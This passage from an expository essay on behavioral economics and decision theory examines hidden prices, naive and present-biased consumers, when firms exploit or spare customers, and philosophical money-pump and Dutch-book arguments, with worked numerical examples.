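If only half the buyers are naive, hidden prices bring in an average of 1.5 per customer, and the visible price falls only to 5.5. Sophisticated buyers pay just the visible price, less than the product costs to supply, and naive buyers cover the difference by paying 8.5.

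| Share of buyers who are naive | Sophisticated buyers pay | Naive buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | (none) | 7.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 9.7 |

The firm earns 1 per customer in every row. A naive buyer does worst when few others share her mistake, because there is less hidden revenue to lower the visible price. This subsidy can also transfer money from poorer to richer customers. In British banking, accounts are typically free and overdraft fees are high, a business model that a judge called a "reverse Robin Hood exercise". The people who pay the fees have significantly lower incomes than the other customers.

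Market power affects the visible price in this formula but not the hidden one, so more competition should lower only the first. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite a study of Portuguese driving schools by Seim and colleagues that fits this prediction. Schools with more competitors charged less for the basic course, but not for the extra services they sold to students who failed the exam.

### Why the right to refuse is not enough

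A monopolist in the same example sets the visible price at 10 and the hidden price at 3. A naive buyer pays 13 for something worth 10, so she loses 3 by buying it. An informed buyer would pay 10 and break even.

Between these extremes, naive buyers start to lose before either firm is a full monopolist. The table shows what buyers pay as market power rises, first when all of them are informed and then when all are naive.

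| Market power t | Informed buyers pay | Naive buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 7 or more | 10 | 13 |

Once t reaches 4, informed buyers will not pay more. Naive buyers see a visible price of only 7, so the firms can keep raising that price until it reaches 10.

The participation constraint applies to what a buyer expects. She buys if v is at least f, regardless of the hidden price a. Her actual loss, compared with not buying, is f + a − v, which is at most a_max because f cannot exceed v. But if a_max were 3,000, the monopolist would charge her 3,010 in total, and she would be just as willing to buy.

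The consumer in Laibson's three-day example knew exactly what each trade gave her, which helped protect her even from a monopolist. A buyer who ignores a price lacks that protection against it, so the model explains limited losses only if something keeps the ceiling on that price low.

### What sets the ceiling

The law caps some hidden charges directly. Gabaix and Laibson mention that Singapore let hotels charge no more than the marginal cost of an international phone call plus 30 Singapore cents. But a cap on each charge may not limit the total. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2012), in *The Market for Deceptive Products*, point out that a firm may be able to impose some hidden fees several times, so the total could easily exceed the value of the product. For example, ten overdraft fees of $30 add up to $300, which is more than the value of an account worth $200 to the customer.

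Substitutes limit other charges. A hotel guest can go out instead of ordering room service, so if a meal elsewhere costs $20 and the taxi $15, she won't pay more than $35 for the same meal in her room. She ignored the price of food when she booked, but before ordering she compares it with the cost of going out, rather than with prices at other hotels. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, similarly suggest interpreting the ceiling on the hidden price as the most a naive customer would pay to continue a service she has already signed up for. In effect, this is a second participation constraint that applies after the customer has committed herself. It limits charges she can see and decline much more than fees that a bank deducts before she hears of them.

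Gabaix and Laibson argue that this kind of fee has an upper limit partly because a customer who faces a high fee might complain or leave the bank. A customer may overlook a $9 charge on a monthly statement but probably won't overlook a $900 one. Their model takes as given how often people notice charges and what they do then, which are empirical questions.

A firm may also stop below the ceiling because hidden charges are costly to collect. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that if the firm bears this cost on its naive customers, it raises the hidden price only until another dollar of charges costs a dollar to collect. Suppose collecting a dollars from a naive customer costs a²/20 dollars in complaints, legal work and administration. The last dollar then costs a/10 dollars to collect, which reaches $1 when the hidden charge is $10. The firm stops there, even if the customer would have paid $50 without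 leaving.

The only limit that always exists is the customer's ability to pay, which is what she owns plus what she can borrow. The basic model leaves this limit out, which is reasonable for printer ink because the other limits apply long before a customer has spent her savings on cartridges. But if there is no law, no substitute and nothing that makes her stop, a firm that sets a = a_max will take everything she owns and can borrow. This happens even though the firm's aim and her mistake are the same as in the case where she lost 3.

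### Why competition may not return the money

Even where the ceiling is low, competition returns the hidden revenue to buyers only if visible prices can fall far enough. Suppose a_max in the example rises from 3 to 9 and all buyers are naive. The formula gives a visible price of −2, so each firm would have to pay people to take its product. If the visible price can't go below zero, buyers pay 9 in total instead of 7, and the firm earns 3 per customer instead of 1.

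One reason for such a floor is that free money attracts people who don't want the product. In *Deception and Consumer Protection*, Heidhues and colleagues cite a German bank that earned €2,560 a year per customer from securities transactions. Even if an account cost the bank €1,500 a year and customers stayed for only one year, the bank would have to give each new customer more than €1,000 to pass the profit back to them. Many people would open an account, collect the money and never use the account.

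Hotels don't have this problem, because minibar and restaurant profits are small compared with the cost of a room. Those profits lower the room's price, but not to zero. Las Vegas casinos offer cheap rooms and flights that attract tourists who don't gamble, but the casinos can break even because they earn so much from those who do.

The law can also create a floor. American mutual funds may not favour new investors over existing ones, so they can't pay people a bonus to join, and the industry keeps the management fees that investors overlook. If this is right, a cap on hidden charges should reduce profits without raising other prices. Bar-Gill and Bubb found suggestive evidence that a 2009 American law on credit cards reduced late-payment fees, over-the-limit fees and banks' profits without changing annual fees or introductory interest rates.

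Suspicion can have the same effect. If a bank offered $500 to anyone who opened an account, people might suspect a catch and stay away. Firms that expect this reaction won't cut their visible prices as far. Heidhues and Kőszegi call this perverse, because firms would compete harder for buyers who suspected nothing.

Buyers may also suspect hidden charges but misjudge their size. In Antler and Spiegler (2025), *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers*, buyers infer hidden charges from the headline price but consider only some of the relevant circumstances. A traveller who sees a cheap room might conclude that it is low season and estimate the extras from that, without considering whether there is anywhere else to eat nearby. The total price is at least as high as it would be with fully rational buyers, but the hidden part is no larger and may be smaller. Buyers who underestimate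 the extras are willing to pay a higher headline price, which draws in firms that are less skilled at charging extras, so the average extra falls. The size of a hidden charge can therefore be a poor guide to how much people overpay.

Competition also fails when customers don't compare offers. Hastings and colleagues studied Mexico's privatised pension accounts, where the funds were nearly identical and no small group of firms dominated the market. After fees, a typical worker's deposit of 100 pesos, earning 5 percent a year after inflation, would be worth 95.4 pesos after five years, compared with about 128 without fees. Investors paid little attention to price, especially where sales forces were large.

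A floor on visible prices also gives firms a reason to raise the ceiling on hidden ones. Without a floor, firms soon cut their visible prices once every rival has copied a new hidden charge, and nobody earns more. When visible prices are already at the floor, a new $1 charge adds $1 to the profit on each customer, even if every rival copies it. Heidhues and colleagues find that a firm may even want its rivals to copy the charge, because they then have less reason to expose it. So a ceiling that depends on which charges firms have thought of so far may not last.

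### Why rivals gain little by educating customers

Gabaix and Laibson use a hotel example to show why an honest competitor can fail to win customers by exposing a rival's hidden charges. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply, and guests also buy $20 of extras that cost it nothing. Competition brings the advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns everyone about Hilton's hidden charges.

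A guest who hears the warning can stay at Hilton and avoid the extras, such as by using her own phone. If this causes her $10 of inconvenience, the room costs her $90 in all, so she still prefers Hilton. Transparent's warning makes Hilton's guests less profitable but wins Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

The argument holds only if enough guests are naive. If only 40 percent of guests buy the extras, Hilton earns $8 per guest from them and charges $92 for the room. An educated guest would then pay $92 and bear $10 of inconvenience, so Transparent would be the better deal. In general, firms can keep the price hidden if the share of naive customers is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which here is 10/20, or one half.

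Heidhues and colleagues give a different reason, for markets where visible prices have reached the floor. They assume that a single firm can inform every customer for free. Firm by firm, silence pays if

s(f + a_max − c) ≥ v − c,

where s is the firm's share of the market. The left side is its profit from going along with the hidden charge, and the right side is the most it could earn by exposing the charge and winning every customer.

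Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run and is worth $120 to the customer. Its visible price is zero and its hidden charges come to $150, so the bank makes $50 on each account. If two banks split the market equally, each earns $25 per customer in the whole market. A bank that disclosed the hidden charges could win every customer, but it could charge at most $120 and earn $20 on each, so neither bank discloses them. With three banks, each earns less than $17 per customer in the whole market, and any of them would earn more by disclosing. But if the account is worth only $90 to the customer, no bank discloses the charges, however many banks there are, because customers who knew about them would not pay enough to cover the account's cost.

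In this model, firms can keep quiet about their charges only if customers pay more in total than the product is worth to them. If the account were worth $200, customers would still want it after learning about the $150, so a bank could announce the charges, undercut them by a dollar and take the whole market. The model therefore doesn't explain the bank customer who pays $90 for an account worth $200. Gabaix and Laibson's explanation fits her better, because many bank fees are avoidable and people who avoid them like the free account.

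The assumption that one firm can inform everybody is also strong. If a firm can inform only a few customers, it has to lower its price for everyone to win those few. But a firm that confuses a few customers can sell to them at a high margin without earning less from the rest. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that, unless firms can charge different people different prices, competition tends to favour confusing customers over educating them. They know of no research on which assumption suits which market, so it's hard to say how much protection honest rivals provide.

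### Contracts for people who mispredict themselves

A customer who understands every price can still pay more than she expects if she mispredicts her own behavior. In *Behavioral Contract Theory*, Kőszegi (2014) uses the term "exploitative contracts" for contracts whose main purpose is to profit from customers' mistakes, including this one.

Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier worked out in 2004 how a firm would price for customers who underestimate their present bias. For goods with immediate burdens and later benefits, such as exercise, the firm charges less for each use than it costs to provide. Suppose a gym visit costs the club $5, and a new member expects to go ten times a month but will actually go four times under either of two plans.

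| | $70 a month, free visits | $20 a month, $5 a visit |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to pay | $70 | $70 |
| She pays | $70 | $40 |
| The visits cost the club | $20 | $20 |
| The club earns | $50 | $20 |

Both plans look equally good to her when she joins, but the first earns the club $30 more. For goods with immediate benefits and later costs, such as gambling or borrowing on a credit card, she underestimates how much she will use them, so the firm charges more than its cost for each use and makes it cheap to sign up.

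In credit contracts, a very small error can become expensive. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider a simplified version of their 2010 model in which a borrower can repay b dollars in the next period without interest or b(1 + r) dollars in the period after. When the first payment is due, she multiplies the later payment by β and delays if β(1 + r) is no more than 1, so the highest interest rate she will accept is (1 − β)/β.

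If β is 0.8, this rate is 25 percent. On a $1,000 loan, she will put off repaying and owe $1,250, because 0.8 × $1,250 is exactly $1,000. An error of 0.01 about her own impatience is enough to cost her the extra $250. If she thought β was 0.81 when she signed, she would have calculated that 0.81 × $1,250 is $1,012.50, which is more than $1,000, and expected to repay on time and pay no interest.

Here the borrower's own preferences set the ceiling on the hidden price. A lender that asked for 30 percent would get nothing, because she would repay on time. For a more impatient borrower the ceiling is higher, and at a β of 0.6 it is 67 percent. The ceiling also rises with the size of the loan, so lenders offer her more credit than she would want if she correctly predicted her own behavior. Competing lenders give the average borrower's interest back as airline miles or cash, but this doesn't undo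 the harm from borrowing too much.

A monopolist may treat slightly naive customers better. In a model that Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler published in 2006, the firm knows that its customers will change their minds, but it can't tell how well each of them foresees this. It could offer slightly naive customers a low basic price with a fee for changing their minds, and earn a little from their error. But very naive customers hardly expect to pay the fee, so they would find this contract very attractive, and the firm would have to give them better terms to keep them on the contract it designed for them. To protect its larger profit from very naive customers, the firm gives up the small one and sells slightly naive customers the same contract as fully sophisticated ones, which holds them to their original plan.

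## Why repeat business can make restraint profitable

A firm that sells to the same customer every month can lose her if it takes too much. Even if it has no rivals and she overlooks its charges when she signs up, it may earn more by taking a little each month for years than by taking everything she has at once.

### A customer who might leave

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Each month a firm takes x dollars from a customer in charges she didn't plan for. The probability that she is still a customer next month, her retention, is s(x), which falls as x rises. The firm values a dollar next month at δ dollars today, where δ is somewhat below 1. If she is worth V to the firm, then V = x + δs(x)V, because the firm collects x now and may have the same customer again in a month. Solving for V gives

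V = x/(1 − δs(x)).

Suppose s(x) = 1 − 0.0001x², so doubling the charge makes her four times as likely to leave. Suppose also that she has $400 in savings and credit, and that the firm could take it all at once and never see her again. The table compares a patient firm (δ = 0.99) with an impatient one (δ = 0.9).

| Monthly charge | Chance she stays | Worth to patient firm | Worth to impatient firm |
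|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 99.75% | $401 | $49 |
| $10 | 99% | $503 | $92 |
| $20 | 96% | $403 | $147 |
| $33 | 89% | $280 | $167 |
| $50 | 75% | $194 | $154 |
| $400, once | 0% | $400 | $400 |

The patient firm does best by charging her about $10 a month, which is worth more to it than draining her of $400. At that rate she stays for 100 months on average and pays about $1,000 in all. That is more than twice what she would have lost by being drained, but she pays it out of her income and it never ruins her.

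The patient firm stops at $10 because charging another dollar would cost it slightly more than it brings in. Raising the charge from $10 to $11 makes the customer 0.21 percentage points more likely to leave. Since she is worth $503 to the firm, the expected loss is about $1.04. Raising the charge from $5 to $6 would cost the firm only 55 cents.

The impatient firm would charge $33 a month if it kept her, but keeping her would be worth only $167, so it takes the $400. With a monthly δ of 0.9, the firm values a dollar a year from now at 28 cents. Few solvent companies are that impatient. But a patient firm would act the same way if it faced a 9 percent chance each month of going out of business, because its δ of 0.99 multiplied by its 0.91 chance of surviving the month is also about 0.9.

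### Why the pattern of departures matters

The patient firm's restraint depends on the shape of s(x). Suppose instead that each extra dollar makes the customer one percentage point more likely to leave, so that s(x) = 1 − x/100. With δ still at 0.99, she is worth $92 to the firm at $10 a month, $99 at $50, and $100 at $100, when she is certain to leave. Because she is never worth more than $100, one more percentage point of risk always costs the firm less than the extra dollar it collects. The firm therefore gains nothing by holding back, and it would rather have the $400.

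Being quicker to leave does not make restraint more profitable. If her chance of staying is s(x) = 1 − x/20, a $20 charge is certain to drive her away, but her value to the firm still rises with the charge up to that point, where it is only $20. A customer who reacts strongly to small charges is worth little to keep, so a firm that can drain her has more reason to do so.

Restraint pays only if small charges barely reduce the chance that a customer stays, while larger ones drive her away at an increasing rate. In an extreme case, she overlooks any charge up to $10 a month and leaves at once if it is higher. The patient firm would then take exactly $10 from her every month, a stream of payments worth $1,000 to it.

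A customer who never notices any charge is worse off. Her retention is 1 whatever the firm charges, so each extra dollar a month is worth $100 to the patient firm, and in the model the firm keeps raising the charge until her money runs out. Repeat business therefore protects only customers who overlook small charges but notice large ones. Data are needed to establish whether real customers leave in this pattern.

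### What a firm has to lose

Economists studied this trade-off in product quality long before they applied it to customers' biases. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when a firm will keep a promise that no court would enforce. In their model, buyers can't judge quality until after they buy. If a firm sells them bad quality as good, they tell everyone else, and nobody buys good-quality products from that firm again. The firm keeps its promise only if the profits it would lose on future sales, discounted to the present, exceed what it gains by cheating once.

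Suppose a bag of good coffee costs $10 to produce and a bag of bad coffee costs $9. If competition drives the price of good coffee down to $10, an honest seller makes no profit and so has no future profit to lose by cheating. A seller who passes off bad coffee as good makes $1 a bag until buyers find out. All sellers would therefore cheat, and buyers who understood this would pay no more than $9.

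Now suppose the price is 10 + p dollars. If the interest rate between purchases is r, honesty is worth p/r per bag and cheating is worth (1 + p)/(1 + r). Honesty is more profitable if the premium, p, is greater than r. For coffee bought monthly, at 1 percent interest a month, a premium of just over a cent is enough. For something bought once a decade, at 5 percent a year, the premium would have to be about 63 cents.

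This assumes that a cheat sells no more bags than an honest firm. Klein and Leffler let the cheat expand, since a firm that is about to lose its customers will want to sell as much as it can first. They find that some premium will still keep firms honest in most cases. At an interest rate of 5 percent, such a premium exists as long as cheating doesn't raise a firm's output by more than 20 times.

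Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money". The premium also creates a difficulty for the view that competition keeps customers' losses small, because a firm with no future profits has no reason to keep its customers. In their solution, firms compete by spending the expected profits in advance on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as an expensive sign with the firm's name or a carpet cut to fit one shop. The firm then makes only a normal return, but it still has an investment to protect.

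The same reasoning seems to apply to the bank that collects $90 a year from a customer in unexpected fees. If the bank spent that money in advance on a gift for opening the account, it has a reason to be careful with her, because it needs her to stay for years to earn the money back. A bank that instead returns the $90 each year through cheaper service earns the same in the long run, but she may bring it no profit at all, in which case it loses nothing by driving her away.

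The buyers in Klein and Leffler's model are much more alert than most bank customers. They always notice when a firm has cheated them, and they know enough about costs to work out which price makes honesty worthwhile for the firm. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that firms gain more from cheating if buyers forget, if they don't all talk to one another, or if uninformed new ones keep arriving. They also assume that a firm caught cheating can't start again in the same trade under a new name. An exploiter who can do that and has a steady supply of new victims loses little by taking all of each one's money.

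A known closing date would also undo the arrangement. In its last period a firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Buyers who expect this won't pay a premium in that period, which leaves the firm with nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. The premium can still deter cheating if buyers know that firms eventually close but don't know when. Naive customers presumably wouldn't reason backwards like this and would go on paying until the end, when the firm has the most to gain by taking all it can from them.

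### When draining pays

In the retention model, a firm drains its customer whenever it can take more from her at once than keeping her is worth. The table shows how fast the value of keeping her falls as the firm becomes less patient, with s(x) = 1 − 0.0001x² as before.

| Monthly discount factor δ | Best monthly charge | Her value if she stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $10 | $503 |
| 0.98 | $14 | $357 |
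| 0.95 | $23 | $229 |
| 0.90 | $33 | $167 |

If she has $400 to lose, the firm switches to draining when δ falls below about 0.984.

The political economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, describes how impatience affects rulers, using the example of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated. Olson reasons that a bandit who settles down and monopolises theft will take only part of what people earn, because people produce more if they can keep the rest. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk.

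The settled bandit still takes as much as he can, raising taxes until another dollar of tax would discourage so much work that he would gain nothing. If he collects a third of all income, he reaches this point when the last dollar of tax reduces the country's income by $3. The patient firm charging $10 a month is in much the same position.

According to Olson, a ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset that is worth more than the tax it will yield that year. Suppose an orchard is worth $1,000 and earns $100 a year, of which the ruler takes a third. Ignoring interest, a ruler would have to expect 30 more years in power before taxing the orchard paid as well as seizing it.

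Olson's theory is about governments and is only an imperfect analogy for firms and their customers. A bank's customer earns the same wage whatever the bank charges her, so it has little reason to worry that she will work less. It holds back because she can leave, which a warlord's subjects usually can't do. But a short horizon should have the same effect in both cases, since an exploiter who won't be there next year gains nothing by leaving money for next year.

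Even a patient firm can make more by draining a customer's savings than by keeping her, if her savings are large and her income is small. The $503 the firm earns by keeping her in the retention model depends on what it can take each month without losing her, not on her savings. If she had $5,000 in savings instead of $400, the best monthly charge would still be $10, but draining her savings would bring in about ten times as much as keeping her.

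The same problem arises in fisheries and whaling. Clark's *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) showed that even an owner with no rivals may make the most money by killing every animal, if the species breeds slowly compared with the return on other investments. Suppose a herd is worth $100,000 and grows by 2 percent a year. The owner can sell $2,000 worth of animals every year without shrinking the herd. But if he sells the whole herd and invests the money at 5 percent, he gets $5,000 a year. Similarly, a firm that could take either $2,000 a year from a retired customer or her $100,000 of savings today would make more by taking the savings.

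This too is an analogy, since Clark writes about animals, and later work suggests it has a limit. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, finds that when an owner's benefit is not simply proportional to the catch, extinction can be the most profitable choice if the initial stock is small enough. With customers, by contrast, large savings are the more tempting target. This is probably because selling a whole fishery's fish at once lowers their price, while the last dollar taken from a savings account is worth as much as the first.

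A firm also gains less from restraint if the customer may leave anyway. If she has a 9 percent chance of moving away each month, whatever the firm charges, then a firm with a δ of 0.99 should treat her as if its δ were 0.9. It therefore drains her, although it is as patient as before. A tourist who will never return is an extreme case, since the firm can profit from her only today.

The more there is to take, the smaller this chance has to be. With $400 at stake, an extra 0.6 percent a month is enough to make draining the better choice, because $400 is already close to what she is worth if she stays. With $200 at stake, it would take almost 6 percent a month.

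Rivals who would take whatever the firm leaves have the same effect. If there is a 9 percent chance each month that someone else will drain her first, the patient firm again expects at most $167 from keeping her, so it has reason to drain her before they do. In Olson's account, roving bandits are so destructive for this reason. Each takes everything because the next would do so anyway, and people stop producing what they can't keep, which leaves little to steal. The comparison with customers is again only an analogy, but it suggests that a firm with exclusive access to a customer has more reason for restraint than one of several that can all reach her money, even though the exclusive firm has no competitors to hold down its prices.

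### Long contracts and present bias

The length of a relationship also affects how much a customer loses by mispredicting her own behavior. Gottlieb and Zhang find that the welfare loss from present bias vanishes as contracts get longer, and this result does not depend on firms fearing that she will leave.

Their three-period example, scaled up to an income of $81, shows how a firm can profit from her mistake. The customer gives future periods half the weight of the present, but she expects to be perfectly patient from the second period on. Her utility in each period is the square root of what she consumes. If she had to choose a fixed plan today, she would take $54 now and $13.50 in each later period. A firm instead offers her $24 now and a choice in the second period:

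- nothing then, and $150 in the third period;
- $24 then, and $7 in the third period.

She expects to wait for the $150, so the contract looks as good to her as the fixed plan. But in the second period she prefers the $24. The firm never pays the $150 and keeps $26 of her $81.

If firms compete, they give this profit back to her. She then gets $36, $36 and $9, although the best plan by her long-run preferences is $27 in each period. In a longer contract, she faces a similar choice in every period. She plans to go without in the next period in return for a large reward, then puts it off when that period comes. Her consumption therefore stays level until the last period, when it falls because she can't put off going without any longer.

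The figures below extend the example to longer contracts, with an income of $27 a period. The last column gives the cut in income that would hurt her as much as the contract does, judged by her long-run preferences.

| Periods | She gets in each period but the last | She gets in the last | Equivalent cut in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $36.00 | $9.00 | 7.4% |
| 12 | $28.80 | $7.20 | 2.0% |
| 120 | $27.17 | $6.79 | 0.2% |

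The damage is $6 or $7 in every row, but it happens only once, so it matters less in a longer contract. If she also discounts the distant future in the ordinary way, the total damage shrinks too. A sophisticated customer doesn't get this benefit, because she knows she would never wait for the $150.

Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *Corrigendum*, repair a technical gap in the original proof. The theorem holds in any equilibrium, but an equilibrium may not exist if the consumer's utility from consumption has an upper limit. A firm may then always be able to gain by moving more of the promised consumption into a future that she will never reach. Square-root utility has no upper limit, so this problem does not affect the example.

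The theorem concerns waste from badly timed consumption, and it doesn't show that firms take less from customers they keep for longer. Gottlieb and Zhang find that when the firm has all the bargaining power, even a long contract with efficient timing leaves the customer worse off than if she had refused it. The firm also earns more from her than it would from a customer who correctly predicted her own behavior. Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz reach a similar result for workers in *Long-term Employment Relations When Agents Are Present Biased*. An employer can keep a naive worker indefinitely on worse terms than she could get elsewhere by promising her a better contract that she always plans to choose later.

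The right to cancel helps customers less in long contracts than in short ones. In a short contract, it can help a strongly present-biased borrower, because lenders won't lend as much to someone who can cancel. In a long enough contract, it can't improve her welfare, because a contract she can't cancel is already close to the best one by her long-run preferences.

Even the narrower result about timing has several exceptions, including contracts over unpleasant tasks. A naive person with work to finish agrees to a plan that puts all the remaining effort into the next period, then postpones some of it when that period arrives. She therefore acts on her short-run impatience throughout the contract, however long it lasts.

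It also fails if firms don't know how present-biased each customer is. A more patient person could sign the contract meant for a less patient one, wait, and collect the $150. To prevent this, firms change the contracts they offer to less patient people, who end up saving too little. Firms don't have this problem if they are unsure only about how well customers foresee their own bias, because the naive contract is the same for all of them.

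The result may also depend on how economists model a customer's beliefs about herself. Chatterjee and Garrett cite 2022 work by Citanna and Siconolfi in which a present-biased person is uncertain how strong her future self-control problems will be. The inefficiency may then persist, and she may borrow too much or too little at the start.

This result holds only if contracts are exclusive, which is the limitation that matters most for everyday lending. If the customer in the example could borrow elsewhere in the second period, she would live on the loan while she waited for the $150. The firm then couldn't afford to promise her the $150, and other lenders could undo any plan that a contract held her to. Gottlieb and Zhang give credit cards as an example of a market without exclusive contracts, where the loss persists however long the customer stays.

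## The view that the exploiter's motives do not matter

Competition, ceilings on hidden prices and repeat business help explain why a firm might take less than it could. Many philosophers would say that none of this matters to the money-pump argument, which is about the customer's preferences, not the trader's motives. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty imagines a customer, Jones, who prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with vanilla. The seller offers to swap it for strawberry, then chocolate, then vanilla again, and lets her choose any price above zero for the first swap. Jones ends up with her original vanilla and less money even if, as Dougherty points out, the seller is a kindly old man who only wants people to have the ice cream they like.

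In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, Jones could lose time or comfort instead of money, as long as she ends up with what she had before and less of something else she cares about.

### What the loss reveals

Frank Ramsey made an early version of the argument in a 1926 essay about degrees of belief. He wrote that someone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability could have "a book made against him by a cunning bettor" and would lose whatever happened.

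Suppose a football fan thinks her team has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of drawing, but only a 70 percent chance of doing one or the other. She will pay $4 for a ticket worth $10 if the team wins, and $4 for a ticket worth $10 if it draws. She will also sell, for $7, a ticket worth $10 if it wins or draws. If the team wins or draws, she collects $10 and pays out $10, and if it loses, all three tickets are worthless, so she ends up $1 poorer whatever the result.

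The two tickets she bought are together equivalent to the one she sold, but she valued the pair at $8 and the single ticket at $7. The philosopher Brian Skyrms took this inconsistency to be the real fault. A consistent person values a set of bets the same way however it is described. David Lewis gave a similar diagnosis, in a passage that Levy quotes, and added that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can always refuse to do business with them.

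Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, agrees that the argument does not depend on real bookmakers, but he places the fault in the fan's beliefs. Ramsey had defined degrees of belief by the bets a person prefers, which makes incoherent beliefs a kind of inconsistent preference. Christensen considers beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought rain more likely than rain or snow, that belief would be defective even though no bet could tempt the being. On his account, a degree of belief makes certain odds fair, other things being equal. If someone can work out in advance how to use those odds to inflict a sure loss, the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs behind them. He does not think this is a conclusive proof.

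Gustafsson's argument is about preferences, and Skyrms and Lewis's diagnosis is harder to apply to them. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has not obviously put two values on the same thing, since each preference compares a different pair. The sign that something is wrong is that she will pay for what she could have kept for free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the basic argument about beliefs leaves open what sort of problem the prospect of a sure loss is, and the same seems true of money pumps.

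### Why the trader may not know more

If the exploiter is only a device for exposing a fault in the agent, he can't have any information that she lacks. A bookmaker who already knows the score can take money from anyone, however consistent. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, infers that the agent must know her own preferences or degrees of belief, since the exploiter has to know them to design his offers. Rabinowicz concedes that this is a lot to assume, because people often don't know how strongly they believe something.

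The consumer must also know in advance which offers are coming. This condition is much stricter than any in the models of hidden prices, where the firm profits because customers overlook a charge. This knowledge also gives her a chance to protect herself.

### The customer who sees it coming

Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who sees which trades are coming can stop trading. He was right about the three-trade cycle, where a person who looks ahead swaps A for C and then refuses the next offer. But this works only because a refusal ends the dealing. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) introduced a pump that works on her even if she looks ahead. In its simplest form, the exploiter repeats any offer she refuses.

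Suppose she again starts with A and $100, and will pay $1 to swap A for C, C for B, or B for A. The trader will make exactly three offers, each for the next swap in the cycle from whatever she is holding. Her final holdings depend only on how many offers she accepts.

| Offers accepted | She ends up with |
|---|---|
| 0 | A and $100 |
| 1 | C and $99 |
| 2 | B and $98 |
| 3 | A and $97 |

To decide what to do, she works backwards from the last offer.

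1. At the third offer she will accept, whatever she is holding, because it gives her something she prefers for $1 and no more offers follow.
2. At the second offer, suppose she has already accepted one swap. If she accepts again, she will end up with three swaps, and if she refuses, with two. She prefers A and $97 to B and $98, so she accepts. If she refused the first offer, her choice is between two swaps and one, and she prefers B and $98 to C and $99, so she accepts in this case too.
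3. At the first offer, she knows that she will accept both of the others. Her choice is between three swaps and two, so she accepts.

She foresees all of this and still pays $3 to end up with A again. She would much rather make no swaps, but refusing once only reduces the number of swaps from three to two. The pump works because the trader is persistent, and he could be persistent for any reason.

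Critics of this method, backward induction, object to the second step, in which she considers what she would do if she had refused the first offer. By her own reasoning, that refusal would have been a mistake. After one mistake, she may reasonably wonder whether she would make another, and if she expects to refuse the later offers too, refusing the first one looks attractive after all.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed their 2020 pump to avoid this objection. The trader first asks her to pay to keep A. If she refuses, he offers B, and if she refuses that, he offers C. Suppose it were rational to refuse to pay. She would then reach the offer of B without having made a mistake, so she would still trust herself. Suppose it were also rational to refuse B. She would then expect to take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B can't be rational, and she would take B. She also prefers A with slightly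 less money to B, so refusing to pay can't be rational either. The argument doesn't depend on what she would think of herself after a mistake.

Dougherty doesn't use backward induction. He gives Jones a pint of each flavour and offers her the same three swaps, regardless of which ones she accepts. Whatever she does about the other two, each swap replaces one pint with a pint she prefers, so she has a reason to accept all three. She ends up as she started, with a pint of each flavour, but has less money. This simpler argument requires her preferences between flavours to stay the same however much ice cream she has. Dougherty admits that it doesn't apply to someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but become transitive when she has two or more.

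An agent with cyclic preferences can also lose out when a trader is trying to give her money. Rabinowicz presents such a case in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001) and summarises it in his 2014 paper. In a version with cents, the trader offers her B for A, then C for B, then A for C, and adds a cent to each swap. She likes each new item less than the one she would give up, and a cent isn't enough to make up for it. If she accepted all three offers, she would have A and three extra cents. But she looks ahead and refuses the first offer, which ends the dealing, so she passes up a certain gain. It would be odd to call the trader an exploiter, since he was willing to give away the three cents he keeps.

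### Whether it is irrational to be exploitable

All these cases show that a certain kind of agent ends up with less than she could have had. Isaac Levi denied that this makes her irrational. When the persistent trader makes the first offer, she can't choose to refuse all three, because she can predict her later choices but not control them. So she never picks an option when a better one is available. Levi compared the $3 to a tax on cyclic preferences, and thought that changing one's preferences to avoid it would be like the fox deciding that the grapes were sour.

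Gustafsson agrees that paying at the first offer seems rational, given her preferences. But he blames the preferences, because their cyclic structure stops her from relying on herself to keep A.

Rabinowicz takes a position in between. A person who decided on all three offers at once would never choose to accept them all, so the pump works only on someone who decides one thing at a time. Most people live that way because planning everything in advance is difficult and they can't always stick to a plan. He concludes that money pumps support the conditional advice to avoid cyclic preferences if you are going to make your decisions separately. He agrees with Levi that it would be unreasonable to put avoiding the tax above everything else.

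If the reason to be consistent is practical, as Rabinowicz thinks, its strength should depend on how much inconsistency costs. A customer who loses $90 a year has less reason to change than one who will lose everything. So banks' limits on what they take are relevant to the advice to be consistent, but not to Christensen's claim about beliefs or Gustafsson's about preferences.

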